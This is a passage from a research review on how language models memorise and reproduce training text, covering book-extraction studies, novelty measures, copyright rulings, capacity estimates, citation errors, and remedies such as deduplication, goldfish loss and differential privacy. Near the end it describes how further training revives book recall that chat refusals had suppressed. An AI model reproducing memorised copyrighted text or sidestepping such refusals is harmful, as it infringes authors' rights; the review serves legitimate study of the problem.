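| Harry Potter | 6,658 | 821 | 9,070 | 6,337 |
| Frankenstein | 8,732 | 474 | 448 | 275 |
| The Hobbit | 8,835 | 205 | 571 | 1,816 |
| A Game of Thrones | 1,091 | 0 | 138 | 836 |

A low percentage can still be a lot of text. Grok 3 reproduced only 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones*, but that is about 3,700 words, more than the roughly 3,200 words that GPT-4.1 reproduced from Harry Potter, which made up 4.0% of the book. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its score does not show how much of the rest it had memorised. Recall also does not penalise surplus text, so Claude's version of *The Great Gatsby* scored 97.5% even though it repeated long passages.

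These figures should not be used to rank the four companies, because Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each chatbot and mostly reported the run that produced the most text.

### Measuring novelty in freely generated text

When nobody is trying to obtain a particular book, there is no single text to compare the output with. Researchers instead compare it with the whole training corpus. An n-gram is a sequence of *n* consecutive words or tokens, and n-gram novelty is the share of an output's n-grams that do not occur in the corpus:

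n-gram novelty = n-grams in the output that are absent from the corpus / all n-grams in the output.

Suppose the corpus consists of two sentences, "the cat sat on the mat" and "the dog slept on the sofa", and the model writes "the cat slept on the mat".

| Length | N-grams in the output | Absent from the corpus | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 6 | none | 0% |
| 2 words | 5 | "cat slept" | 20% |
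| 3 words | 4 | "the cat slept", "cat slept on" | 50% |
| 4 words | 3 | all three | 100% |

Novelty always rises with *n*-gram length, so a novelty figure is meaningless without that length. It also needs a human baseline, because people reuse common phrases too.

McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2021), in *How much do language models copy from their training data*, had OpenAI's GPT-2 and three smaller models continue real texts, and compared the results with what the human writers had written next. In the output of the smaller models, which were trained on Wikipedia, only 2–3% of two-word sequences were new, compared with 6% in the human text. For three-word sequences, the figures were 17–22% and 31%. For sequences longer than six words, the models' text was more novel than the human text.

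However, GPT-2 sometimes reproduced passages of more than 1,000 words. McCoy and colleagues suspected that such passages occur many times in the training data. The Wikipedia collection, for example, had 159 articles about different years of the Boat Race, a rowing competition. All three smaller models produced the same 100-word passage from these articles, and that passage occurs 56 times in the collection.

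Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, found the opposite pattern in a larger model, Pythia 12B. About 8% of its two-token sequences were new, against 5% in human writing, but only 93% of its ten-token sequences were new, against 98%. The choice of human text may explain part of the disagreement over long sequences. McCoy and colleagues used text held back from the same collection as the training data. When Merrill and colleagues tried this with Pythia's collection, a quarter of the held-back documents shared at least 50 consecutive tokens with the training data, which made the human writing look copied. They therefore used Reddit posts and scientific papers written after the collection was finished.

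Lowering the decoding temperature to 0.5 reduced the share of Pythia's ten-token sequences that did not appear in its training data from 93% to 71%. Many of the copied sequences were software licences and boilerplate code, including the opening of a licence that occurs about 45,000 times in that data.

### Copying in answers to ordinary requests

Few people use completion models such as GPT-2 and Pythia directly. Aerni and colleagues tested chatbots that were current in 2024, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, on 3,696 ordinary prompts such as requests for a travel blog post, a tutorial or a film review. The companies do not disclose their training data, so the researchers searched ten terabytes of web text instead. They calculated an overlap rate, the share of an answer's characters that lie inside a string of at least 50 characters found in that text.

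The average overlap rate ranged from about 7% for Google's Gemini models to just over 15% for Claude 3 Opus. The median for people writing stories, explanations and film reviews was zero. Rates were similar in two large collections of real conversations between users and somewhat older chatbots, so the result does not depend on the researchers' choice of prompts.

Explanatory writing had three to ten times as much overlap as creative writing, and encyclopaedia articles averaged more than 27%. Some of this overlap is only stock phrasing. To see whether memorisation also played a part, Aerni and colleagues asked for news articles about events before and after each model's training data ended. The overlap rate was almost twice as high for the earlier events. Changing the temperature had almost no effect on overlap, unlike with Pythia.

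Long copies were much rarer. About 2.5% of answers contained a matching string of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000 characters. Claude 3 Opus reproduced 1,170 characters of a Wikipedia article about black holes. Most of the longest matches contained computer code, although no task was specifically about programming.

The human film reviews had an average overlap of more than 7% despite their median of zero. Aerni and colleagues found that, of the 135 reviews with at least 80% overlap, 101 were copies of older reviews on the same site and 21 were copies from other sites. A small number of copied reviews had raised the average, so the median better reflects how people normally write.

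### Newer measurements

Later studies suggest that findings from completion models do not carry over directly to chatbots. Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, compared the completion and chat versions of OLMo 7B. When the models were asked for a line of poetry, 41% of the completion model's five-word sequences were new, compared with 71% of the chat version's and 36% of those in the human reference lines. When the task was to solve a physical problem with household objects, the chat version reached 56%, slightly below the human 60%. An earlier study had found that chat training makes text less original. Padmakumar and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the earlier study searched general web text rather than the model's own training data. They tested only one pair of models, so the question is still open.

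Padmakumar and colleagues combine novelty with a quality score, because random nonsense would score 100% for novelty. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) instead compares n-gram novelty with readers' judgements of whether an expression makes sense, suits its context and seems new.

In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) make the most direct comparison between what models can copy and what they do copy. They tested three completion models whose full training data is public, the largest being OLMo 3 32B. Some prompts were the first 50 tokens of training documents, and others were natural sentences absent from the training data. For OLMo 3, they discarded 826 of 2,000 everyday English sentences because its training data contained them word for word.

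When the prompts were natural sentences, at most 0.03% of outputs were copied in full and at least 50 tokens long. When the prompts were the openings of training documents, the figure was between 0.14% and 0.52%. With no prompt, the models copied about as much as they did with those openings, or more, in three of the four pairings of model and corpus. Most of this unprompted copying was of licences, code and templates that occur many times in the training data.

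Barmina and colleagues express the comparison as a propensity score:

propensity = copying without training text in the prompt / (copying without it + copying with it).

A score of 0.5 means that the model copies equally in both conditions. For OLMo 3, average near-verbatim recall was 0.025 with no prompt and 0.009 when prompted with training text, which gives a score of 0.025 / (0.025 + 0.009), or about 0.74. The score does not measure the amount of copying, because recall of 0.25 and 0.09 would give the same result. The measured recall figures are averages over many matching documents, so they cannot be compared with the percentages for whole books.

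*Mimir* (2026), which presents a model with fewer than two billion parameters, uses the same approach. The model's responses to 1,000 ordinary prompts in English and Danish had matches of 50 or more tokens with only two training documents. When the prompts were the openings of training documents, the responses had such matches with 847 documents. The paper reports each count as a share of all the documents in one part of the training data. These shares look tiny because each of the four parts holds between 1.8 million and 92 million documents, most of which a few thousand prompts could never have drawn on.

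Two other studies checked for copying as a side question. In *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs* (2026), models filled gaps in published texts, and only 1,624 of about 1.28 million responses (0.13%) closely matched the missing words. The check would not have caught text copied from elsewhere. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), models as recent as OpenAI's GPT-6-sol wrote research papers from the titles and abstracts of real ones. The text these papers shared with the originals included a standard reference entry, titles from the prompt and a widely reprinted table of dataset statistics, none of which points to memorisation of the original paper itself.

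Neither study compared chatbot answers with human writing across everyday tasks. Aerni and colleagues did, but their range of 7% to 15% describes the chatbots of 2024 and may not hold for current ones.

### What courts have treated as a copy

In November 2025, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a song-lyrics case brought by GEMA, a German music-rights society. According to Ahmed and colleagues, the court found that lyrics memorised in the model and lyrics in its outputs can both be infringing copies, and the case was under appeal in January 2026. Rath's *Klage der Gema* (2026), published in the newspaper *taz*, reports that the same court ruled against the music generator Suno in July 2026 and that Suno must pay damages. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) adds that the court again treated memorisation as copying and compared the model to a compressed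 MP3 file.

London's High Court took a different view in November 2025, when it held that Stability AI's image generator did not store Getty Images' pictures and so was not an infringing copy. Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. Two US judgments have held that training can be fair use, but the plaintiffs in those cases had not shown that the model could reproduce much of their work. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested that Google could be liable for infringing answers from Gemini, although such opinions do not bind the court.

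## Why models copy some texts and garble others

Llama 3.1 70B can reproduce almost all of *1984* but less than 2% of most other books in the same test. Repetition probably explains much of this difference, because a model is more likely to reproduce a passage that occurs many times in its training data. Model size, prompt length and the predictability of the text also affect how much a model reproduces.

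### Repetition, size and prompt length

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, measured the first three effects. They tested GPT-Neo, a family of open models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters (weights), on sequences from its training data, an 825-gigabyte text corpus called the Pile. A random sample would have contained very few heavily repeated sequences, so they drew equal numbers from each band of repetition, up to about 900 copies. They prompted the model with the start of each sequence and counted the sequence as extracted if greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, reproduced its last 50 tokens exactly.

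All three relations were roughly log-linear, which means that multiplying the factor by a fixed amount adds a fixed number of percentage points to the extraction rate. For model size, the relation was

share extracted (%) ≈ constant + 19 × log₁₀(number of parameters).

A tenfold increase in model size raised the extraction rate by 19 percentage points, so going from 1.3 billion to 6 billion parameters would add about 13 points. The rate also rose with the logarithm of the number of copies of a sequence in the training data and of the prompt length. The largest model completed 33% of the sequences when given 50 tokens of context and 65% when given 450.

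To check whether larger models were just better at guessing, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2 models, which had learned from a different collection of web text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the sequences, mostly number series and common phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. Larger GPT-2 models did not show the same growth. These percentages come from a sample with many duplicates, so only the trends apply more widely. Carlini and colleagues estimated that the largest model had memorised at least 1% of the Pile as a whole.

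The trends are averages and may not hold for a single work. In tests by Cooper and colleagues, the smaller Pythia 12B had higher coverage of *Sandman Slim* than Llama 3.1 70B at the 50% threshold. Longer prompts also bring diminishing returns. Even with 800 tokens of context, Llama 3.1 70B could not complete one stretch of about 45,000 characters in Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, although it had memorised most of the book.

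### Near-copies and reworded facts

Counting exact copies understates repetition. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) wrote 100 artificial passages of 100 tokens, planted each in a public-domain book and fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the books. They measured how well the model's predictions distinguished the planted passages from similar ones absent from its training data. The score, AUC, is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

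| Versions planted in the book | AUC |
|---|---|
| One copy | 0.59 |
| Ten identical copies | 0.90 |
| Ten versions, with 4 tokens changed in each variant | 0.87 |
| Ten versions, with 32 tokens changed in each variant | 0.68 |

Near-copies with four changed tokens strengthened the model's memory of the original, as measured by AUC, almost as much as exact copies did. AUC measures detection, so a high score does not mean the model could recite the passage. In the Pile, almost 30% of the repeated sequences that Shilov and colleagues examined also had at least one near-copy that differed by no more than four tokens, and 10% had as many near-copies as exact ones. Counting only exact copies therefore misses part of the cause, and removing only exact duplicates leaves much of the repetition in place.

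Training on a fact in varied wording seems to help a model learn it, while repeating the same wording seems to encourage copying. Kirchenbauer and colleagues fine-tuned Llama and Gemma models on documents about fictional events, mixed with ordinary web text so that the fiction made up 5% of the training examples. After repeated passes, the models could complete the training documents word for word, but almost none of the held-out documents. They answered questions about the events better after training on varied news articles, blog posts and encyclopaedia entries than after training on structured lists of the same facts. The lists formed a smaller training set, so the models went through them more often, which may explain part of the gap.

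### Predictable text

Researchers disagree about whether predictable text is easier to memorise. They measure predictability by entropy, which is low when only a few tokens are likely to come next and high when many are. *Skewed Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) links memorisation to prefixes that have few different continuations. A proposed Entropy-Memorization Law also suggests that predictable text is easier to memorise. Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026) credit the law to Huang and colleagues in *Beyond the Black Box*. As *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) describes it, the number of token errors a model makes when reciting training text rises linearly with the text's entropy.

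*Understanding Memorisation in LLMs* (2024) found the opposite for random strings when it trained models repeatedly on strings drawn from alphabets of 2 to 26 letters. Early on, the models did better on the low-entropy strings because there were fewer letters to guess from, but they reached perfect recall first on the strings from the two largest alphabets. Llama 2 13B memorised the two- and four-letter strings last, and other models never fully memorised them.

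Part of this conflict comes from the choice of measure. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* compared several measures at the point in training when a model predicted unseen text best. The model had memorised nearly all the strings in a low-entropy language and none in a high-entropy one, according to a test of raw recall with a fixed threshold. But it had memorised nearly every string in the high-entropy language according to measures that allow for what it could have predicted anyway. A developer worried about what users will see needs the raw measure, while someone trying to prove a model learned from a particular book needs the adjusted one.

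Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Frequency*, questioned whether repetition counts are enough to explain memorisation. They divided about 10,000 sequences from the Pile into memorised and non-memorised groups, using a score for how much of each continuation the Pythia models reproduced. For Pythia 12B, the memorised group's average score rose only from 0.95 to 0.99 as the number of repetitions increased from 0 to 60. The trend is flat partly because the same score defined the groups.

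About 79% of the memorised sequences were low in redundancy, meaning most of their tokens were hard to predict from the others. Inserting, deleting, replacing or shuffling tokens in the prefix reduced the memorised group's scores by 0.6 and the other group's by 0.01. The smaller drop is not very informative, because scores that are already low cannot fall far. According to the abstract, more redundant content is more memorable. This conflicts with the 79% figure, so the paper does not settle whether redundancy helps or hinders memorisation. It better supports the narrower claim that a model's recall of a memorised passage depends heavily on the wording of the prompt.

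### How much a model can store

A model with a limited number of parameters can store only a limited amount of text. Morris and colleagues (2025), in *How much can language models memorize?*, estimated the limit with random data. Random data contains no grammar or facts, so a model can predict it better than chance only by storing it. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, adapted the method to a simpler task in which each of *n* examples has one random label from *V* possibilities:

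bits stored = Σ [log₂ *V* + log₂ P(correct label)], summed over the *n* examples.

If there are 1,024 possible labels, a blind guess has a probability of 1/1,024 and scores 0 bits. A model that gives the correct label a probability of 1/2 has stored 10 − 1 = 9 bits, and a model that is certain of it has stored all 10. The researcher trains the same model on larger and larger random datasets until the total number of bits stored stops rising, and takes the highest total as the model's capacity. Repeating this for models of different sizes gives the number of bits stored per parameter. Morris and colleagues estimated about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models.

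For the GPT-Neo model with 6 billion parameters, this gives

6 billion × 3.6 = 21.6 billion bits, or 2.7 gigabytes.

The model's storage capacity is about 0.3% of the 825 gigabytes in the Pile. However, a model has to store only what it cannot predict. If English text contains roughly one bit of unpredictable information per character, the Pile holds about 825 billion bits, and the model could store at most 2.6% of them, even if it used its weights for nothing else. The estimate that this model memorised at least 1% of the Pile is consistent with that limit. The comparison is rough because a passage that occurs 500 times in the corpus counts 500 times in a random sample, but the model needs to store it only once.

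Measured capacity varies, and other studies have found less than 3.6 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, found a capacity of 2 bits per parameter for simple facts, such as the capital of a country. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* that the model had to see each fact 1,000 times to reach that figure, and that capacity fell to 1 bit with 100 exposures. Song and Ye measured about 0.785 bits in small two-layer models. At that rate, the model in the example could store about 0.6% of the Pile instead of 2.6%.

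Basareh and colleagues also dispute that capacity grows in proportion to the number of parameters. They tuned the training settings for each model and showed it every fact up to 40,000 times. In one-layer models, the number of facts that a model could memorise perfectly grew exponentially with its width (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the model). This is weak evidence that a large model could store much more of a real corpus, because their largest dataset had only 49,920 facts and their parameter count left out the table of token representations, which grew with the dataset. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues that models have far less room for arbitrary facts than their parameter count suggests, because training discourages pure memorisation and structured knowledge takes up most of the capacity.

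Capacity may also explain why larger models need fewer repetitions. If *f* is the share of a model's capacity that a dataset would fill, Song and Ye found that

passes needed to memorise the dataset ≈ 12.1 × e^(11.1*f*).

A dataset that would fill half of a model's capacity takes about 3,100 passes. In a model twice as large, the same dataset fills a quarter of the capacity and takes about 190. These figures come from a formula fitted to small models and random labels, so the exact numbers will not carry over to language models trained on ordinary text.

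Total capacity cannot explain why Llama 3.1 70B memorised one novel and not another. Under the same assumption of one bit per character, the 270,870 characters of *The Great Gatsby* would need the capacity of about 75,000 parameters, roughly a millionth of the model. Defendants in copyright cases have cited low average extraction rates to describe memorisation as a rare "bug", but the book-by-book results of Cooper and colleagues show why an average cannot settle a claim about one novel.

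### One hundred references

Niimi measured copying and invention on one scale in a citation experiment. GPT-4.1 generated 100 references, five for each of 20 computer-science topics, including the Swin, Goodfellow and Kossen references discussed earlier. Niimi checked them all against Google Scholar and found that 15 were completely correct, 68 described a real paper but contained errors, and 17 matched no known paper.

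Nobody outside OpenAI can count how often each reference appears in the training data, so Niimi used the paper's citation count as a stand-in. The accuracy measure was the cosine similarity between numerical representations of the generated and the real reference, where 1 means a near-perfect match. The fitted line was

similarity ≈ 0.129 + 0.088 × ln(citations).

The correlation was strong (*r* = 0.75), and similarity rose by about 0.2 with each tenfold increase in citations. This trend is based on 81 references to real papers. It excludes the 17 invented papers, which have no real reference to compare with, so placing them at the bottom of the same scale is an interpretation.

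Niimi also identified two thresholds. The first, about 90 citations, is the midpoint of a fitted S-shaped curve, and the paper treats it as the point where recall begins to replace improvisation. Niimi found the second, 1,248 citations, by inspecting the data, where it is the lowest count in a cluster of near-perfect references. Above it, the model reproduced some references almost exactly, including one with 12 authors. However, the fitted line gives a similarity of only 0.76 at 1,248 citations, and the published errors include papers with 2,613, 3,143, 12,218 and 19,612 citations. The second threshold is therefore better understood as the level where near-verbatim recall starts to appear than as a guarantee of it.

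Accuracy also varied between the parts of a reference. The table covers the 68 partly wrong references.

| Field | Correlation with log citations | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Title | 0.60 | Improves from low counts |
| First author | 0.50 | Improves from low counts |
| Co-authors | 0.57 | Almost always wrong below about 1,000 citations |
| Journal | 0.37 | Almost always wrong below about 1,000 citations |
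| Pages | 0.31 | Unreliable even at high counts |
| Volume | 0.25 | Unreliable even at high counts |
| Year | 0.04 | No clear relation |

Niimi attributes the order to where each detail appears. Web pages and articles often mention a paper's title and first author, but volume and page numbers rarely appear outside reference lists. A correct title and first author are therefore poor evidence that the rest of a citation is right.

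Years need a different explanation, and Niimi suggests that the model guesses a plausible date from the topic. The prompt may also have influenced the years, because it asked for recent papers and its format example contained the year 2023. The generated year is 2023 in all four of the paper's detailed error cases.

The experiment is also limited to 100 references from one model in one field, and the model chose which papers to cite, so they are not a random sample of the literature. The citation counts date from October 2025, more than a year after the model's training data ended. Niimi cites a later study of 1,000 references in which GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash also invented papers. The problem is therefore not confined to GPT-4.1, but the later study does not confirm the thresholds. A later section explains a separate theorem about facts that appear only once in the training data.

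### Do similar memories merge?

Repetition does not explain every error, because the blended Goodfellow reference involves an article with 19,612 citations. For such cases, Niimi turns to associative memory, a kind of network that stores patterns and recovers a whole pattern from part of it. The stored patterns are like hollows in a landscape, and an incomplete input rolls into the nearest one. When two hollows are close together, they can merge, and the network then settles on a mixture it never stored. On this account, a rare record is especially likely to be garbled, because the output can shift towards a similar record that the model has learned better.

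Modern versions compare the input with every stored pattern and return a weighted average. If *sᵢ* is the similarity between the input and pattern *i*, then

weight of pattern *i* = e^(β*sᵢ*) / Σ e^(β*sⱼ*), summed over all stored patterns *j*.

The constant β controls how strongly the closest match dominates. If β is 10 and two patterns have similarities of 0.90 and 0.50, the first gets 98% of the weight and the network recovers it almost exactly. If the similarities are 0.90 and 0.88, the split is 55% to 45% and the output is a blend. Attention, the step in which a language model combines information from different tokens, uses a calculation of the same form, which is the basis for the analogy.

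Pham (2026), in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, found such mixtures in diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. When the training set was small, the models reproduced its images. Once the training set exceeded their capacity, they began to produce certain new images repeatedly, and with still more data they produced varied new images instead. Larger models needed larger training sets to go through this change, as expected if capacity explains the change. Pham also studied diffusion models for text, but not models that predict one token at a time, such as GPT-4.1.

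The Goodfellow reference fits the account quite well, since it mixes records with similar titles. Both of Goodfellow's papers are very widely cited, so the similarity of their titles seems to have mattered more than rarity.

Another of Niimi's examples fits this explanation less well. When asked about a marketing technique called RFM analysis, GPT-4.1 produced a reference that combined some authors' names from one real paper, the start of the title from a second and the journal from a third. The three papers have little in common beyond marketing, so it is not obvious why their records would merge.

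A simpler explanation may be that the model chose each volume number to match the year it had just written, since the required format put the year first. The real Goodfellow article appeared in volume 63 of *Communications of the ACM* in 2020, so volume 66 is correct for 2023, and the model wrote "2023" and "66". It also assigned a 2022 journal article on Switch Transformers, a type of language model, to the 2023 volume of a conference's proceedings, and again gave the volume number that matches that year. Ordinary next-token prediction can produce this kind of consistency without the model retrieving a blended record as a whole.

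Niimi presents the associative-memory account as a conceptual analogy, not a demonstrated mechanism. A direct test would be to train models on fictional references and vary the number of similar records while keeping each record's frequency constant. If blending increased with the number of similar records, that would support the account.

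## Reducing the copying of training text

Models mostly copy text they have seen many times, so the first remedy is to remove duplicate text from the corpus before training. Developers can also change how the model learns from the corpus. After training, they can edit the model, fine-tune it to refuse, or block copied output. These later remedies are weaker, but they are often the only choice for someone who builds on another company's model.

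### Removing duplicates before training

In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) searched four text collections for duplicates. One was C4, which holds 360 million web documents. Its developers had already tried to remove repeats, but a 61-word sentence about wedding designs still occurred 61,036 times.

To find exact repeats without comparing every pair of documents, which would take far too long, Lee and colleagues joined the whole corpus into one string and built a suffix array, which lists every position in the string in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. Repeated passages then sit next to each other. For the word "banana", the list begins "a", "ana", "anana". The neighbours "ana" and "anana" both start with "ana", which occurs twice in the word. A program reads down the list once, and where two neighbours start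 with the same 50 or more tokens, it deletes the shared passage from one of the documents.

Exact matching misses pages built from a template, such as two flight advertisements in C4 that differ only in their places, dates and number of flights. For these, Lee and colleagues used MinHash, which estimates how many 5-grams two documents have in common:

overlap *J* = 5-grams found in both documents / 5-grams found in either.

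The program turns each document's 5-grams into a signature of 9,000 numbers and compares the signatures in 450 groups of 20. The chance of flagging a pair with overlap *J* is 1 − (1 − *J*²⁰)⁴⁵⁰, which is 99.5% for an overlap of 0.8 but only 1.6% for 0.6. A slower comparison then checks the flagged pairs and counts them as duplicates only if their edit distance is less than 20% of the longer document's length.

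Exact matching removed 7.18% of the tokens in C4, and MinHash identified 3.04% of its documents as near-duplicates. Lee and colleagues then trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on each version of C4 and generated 100,000 texts from each model without a prompt. The table gives the share of generated tokens that were part of a copied string of at least 50 tokens.

| Training data | After one pass | After two passes |
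|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.93% | 1.57% |
| Near-duplicate documents removed | 0.19% | 0.26% |
| Exact repeats removed | 0.14% | 0.17% |

After Lee and colleagues removed duplicate text from the training corpus, models copied about ten times less, though the reduction was somewhat smaller after two training passes over the corpus deduplicated with MinHash. The models predicted other text as well as before, and sometimes better, as measured by perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better). Training on the smaller corpus also takes less computation.

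Models trained on cleaned data still copied some text, and they copied more when the prompt came from a document with duplicates in the original corpus than when it came from a unique one. Carlini and colleagues tested the same models and suggested that any method fast enough to deduplicate hundreds of gigabytes will miss some duplicates, partly because "duplicate" has several valid definitions. Near-copies are especially easy to miss, and they also make a model more likely to memorize a passage.

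### Leaving tokens out of the loss

Because some repeats survive any cleaning, Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs*, changed the training itself. Ordinary training reduces a number called the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts each token from the ones before it:

loss = −(1/*L*) Σ log P(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁), over all *L* tokens.

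The goldfish loss takes the same average but leaves out about one token in *k*. If *k* is 4 and training simply skips every fourth token, an example sentence looks like this (treating each word as one token):

| The | ferry | leaves | the | old | harbour | at | noon | and | returns | before | dark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| learn | learn | learn | skip | learn | learn | learn | skip | learn | learn | learn | skip |

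The model still processes the skipped tokens as context, so it learns to continue "at noon" with "and". But it is never trained to predict "noon" after "at". If it later starts to reproduce the sentence, it has to predict that word from general patterns in English. It will probably predict the skipped "the" correctly, but "noon" is harder because "dawn", "nine" and many other words also fit. After a wrong prediction, the next words are also less likely to match the training passage.

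Skipping tokens in training reduces copying more for long passages than for short ones. Suppose a model has memorised a passage and gives each correct next token a probability of 99.9%. It will reproduce 256 tokens in full 77% of the time. If training skipped a third of the tokens and the model guesses each of those with a probability of 95%, the figure falls to about 1%. For 16 tokens, it falls only from 98% to 75%, so the model would still copy most short phrases.

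Skipping every fourth position fails when the same news article appears on several sites under headers of different lengths. Each copy then has different gaps, so the model can learn every word from the copies combined. Hans and colleagues therefore use the preceding text to decide which tokens to skip. A hash function converts the 13 tokens before each position into a number between 0 and 1, and training skips the token at that position if the number is below 1/*k*. The same 13 tokens always lead to the same choice. A near-copy can still fill the gaps, because one changed token can alter the choice at each of the next 13 positions.

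Hans and colleagues tested the goldfish loss under deliberately severe conditions, training a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for 100 passes over 100 Wikipedia articles. The model could reproduce 84 of the articles verbatim after ordinary training, but none after training with the goldfish loss (*k* = 4). They also trained a smaller model on 20 billion tokens that included 2,000 Wikipedia passages, each repeated 50 times. When they used the goldfish loss with *k* = 3 or 4, the model's continuations of these passages were about as close to the originals as those of a model not trained on them.

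Later studies used the goldfish loss on larger models. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) measured overlap with the training text on a scale where 1 is a perfect copy. According to the paper, an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model scored above 0.95 on most test passages after 128 exposures. Models trained with the goldfish loss stayed below 0.4, although it skipped only 2% of tokens. *Apertus* (2025), which presents a family of open models, describes a more efficient version that selects the skipped tokens while loading the data.

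The goldfish loss cannot undo memorisation from earlier training. *Democratizing AI* (2025) used it with *k* = 2 to continue training models of 70 and 405 billion parameters on Wikipedia pages. Exact copying fell to about the level for pages left out of this extra training, but it rose slightly in the 405-billion-parameter model as training went on, probably because that model had already memorised the skipped tokens during pretraining. For fine-tuning, *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning* (2025) reports that a penalty based on n-grams reduced copying more than the goldfish loss did on every model tested except Mistral 7B.

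The main drawback is extra training. With *k* = 4, a developer needs 26.7 billion tokens of text to learn from 20 billion. The method also does not guarantee that a model won't copy. When Hans and colleagues used beam search with 30 partial texts, the model trained with *k* = 3 still resisted copying, but models trained with larger values reproduced more text than they did under greedy decoding. An outsider can still find out whether a text was in the training data. With *k* = 4, one statistical test identified 88.5% of the training passages while wrongly flagging 0.1% of unseen ones.

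### Differential privacy

Differential privacy does give a guarantee, which limits how much any one piece of training text can affect the model. Two parameters, ε (epsilon) and δ (delta), set the limit. Take two corpora, *D* and *D*′, that differ in one piece of text, and any set *S* of models that training might produce. Training is differentially private if

P(training on *D* gives a model in *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(training on *D*′ gives a model in *S*) + δ.

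Smaller values of the privacy parameter give stronger protection. The usual method calculates how each piece of text would change the model's weights and shrinks any change that exceeds a fixed size. It then sums the changes over a large batch and adds random noise to hide the contribution of any single piece.

*VaultGemma* (VaultGemma Team, 2025) describes a one-billion-parameter Google model pretrained entirely in this way. Its guarantee has ε = 2 and δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ and covers sequences of 1,024 tokens. With this ε, including a given sequence in training can multiply the chance of an outcome by at most about e², or 7.4. An outcome with a one-in-a-million chance when the sequence is left out therefore has a chance of at most about 7.4 in a million when it is included. The team used batches of about 518,000 sequences to keep the noise from swamping what the model learned.

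The team then took about a million samples of training text, prompted the model with 50 tokens from each and compared its next 50 tokens with the original. They found no copies, even when they counted near matches, with an edit distance of up to 10%. Every Gemma model trained without differential privacy had copied some text in this test.

The loss of quality was large, as these benchmark scores show.

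| Model | Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | Sentence completion (HellaSwag) | Easy science questions (ARC-E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 11.2 | 39.1 | 51.8 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 39.8 | 61.0 | 71.3 |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 6.0 | 47.9 | 51.1 |

The team compares VaultGemma's usefulness to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. Of these three tests, its performance fell most on trivia, which depends most on recalling particular facts.

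Repeated text weakens the guarantee because each copy counts as a separate sequence. Some documents could enter VaultGemma's training data up to seven times. For seven copies, ε rises to 14 and the factor e^ε to about 1.2 million, which is too large to offer practical protection. A developer who wants the guarantee to cover a whole text therefore has to remove duplicates first. Still, VaultGemma's clean test result suggests that actual copying can be far below the limit the guarantee sets.

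### Removing text from a trained model

A developer who discovers copying after training can try to remove the memorised text from the weights. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) reports a method that reduced memorisation in the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model from 89.31% to 6.96% of the sequences tested, but perplexity on test text rose by about 50%, from 19.46 to 29.15. In the 2.8-billion-parameter version, memorisation fell from 52.87% to 6.93% and perplexity rose by 30%.

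Competing methods with a similar effect on perplexity left memorisation above 84%, and those that came close to the same reduction in memorisation raised perplexity by 20% to 77% and took longer. The paper attributes the drawbacks of removal to the fact that a pretrained model does not cleanly separate the text to forget from the text to keep. Hans and colleagues recommend preventing memorisation during training and using later removal only for minor corrections.

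### Refusals and output filters

Companies that run chatbots also train them to refuse requests for copyrighted text. This changes the output but leaves much of the memorised text in the weights. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) compared the completion and chat versions of Llama 3.1 405B. By their measure, the completion version could reproduce up to 92% of a book, and the chat version between 10.5% and 24.5%. They also found that further training can make a model recall books it had seemed not to reproduce.

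Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues are among those who dispute Liu and colleagues' percentages because of the short matches and missing controls described earlier. Cooper also points out that the study reports coverage of 20–51% in 24 of its 243 results, even though no single output in those cases contained more than 20 consecutive words of the passage it was meant to reproduce. Liu and colleagues did compare their outputs with unrelated books and report that chance matches were well below their results, but this is not a full matched comparison.

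The criticism applies mainly to the coverage percentages, which are a poor guide to how much recall returns. In Liu and colleagues' own breakdown, runs of at least 50 words account for only 5.6% of the matched text in one main experiment and 1.7% in the other. Recall does return for some books, however. In one of the retrained models, such runs cover 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*, far more than chance could explain.

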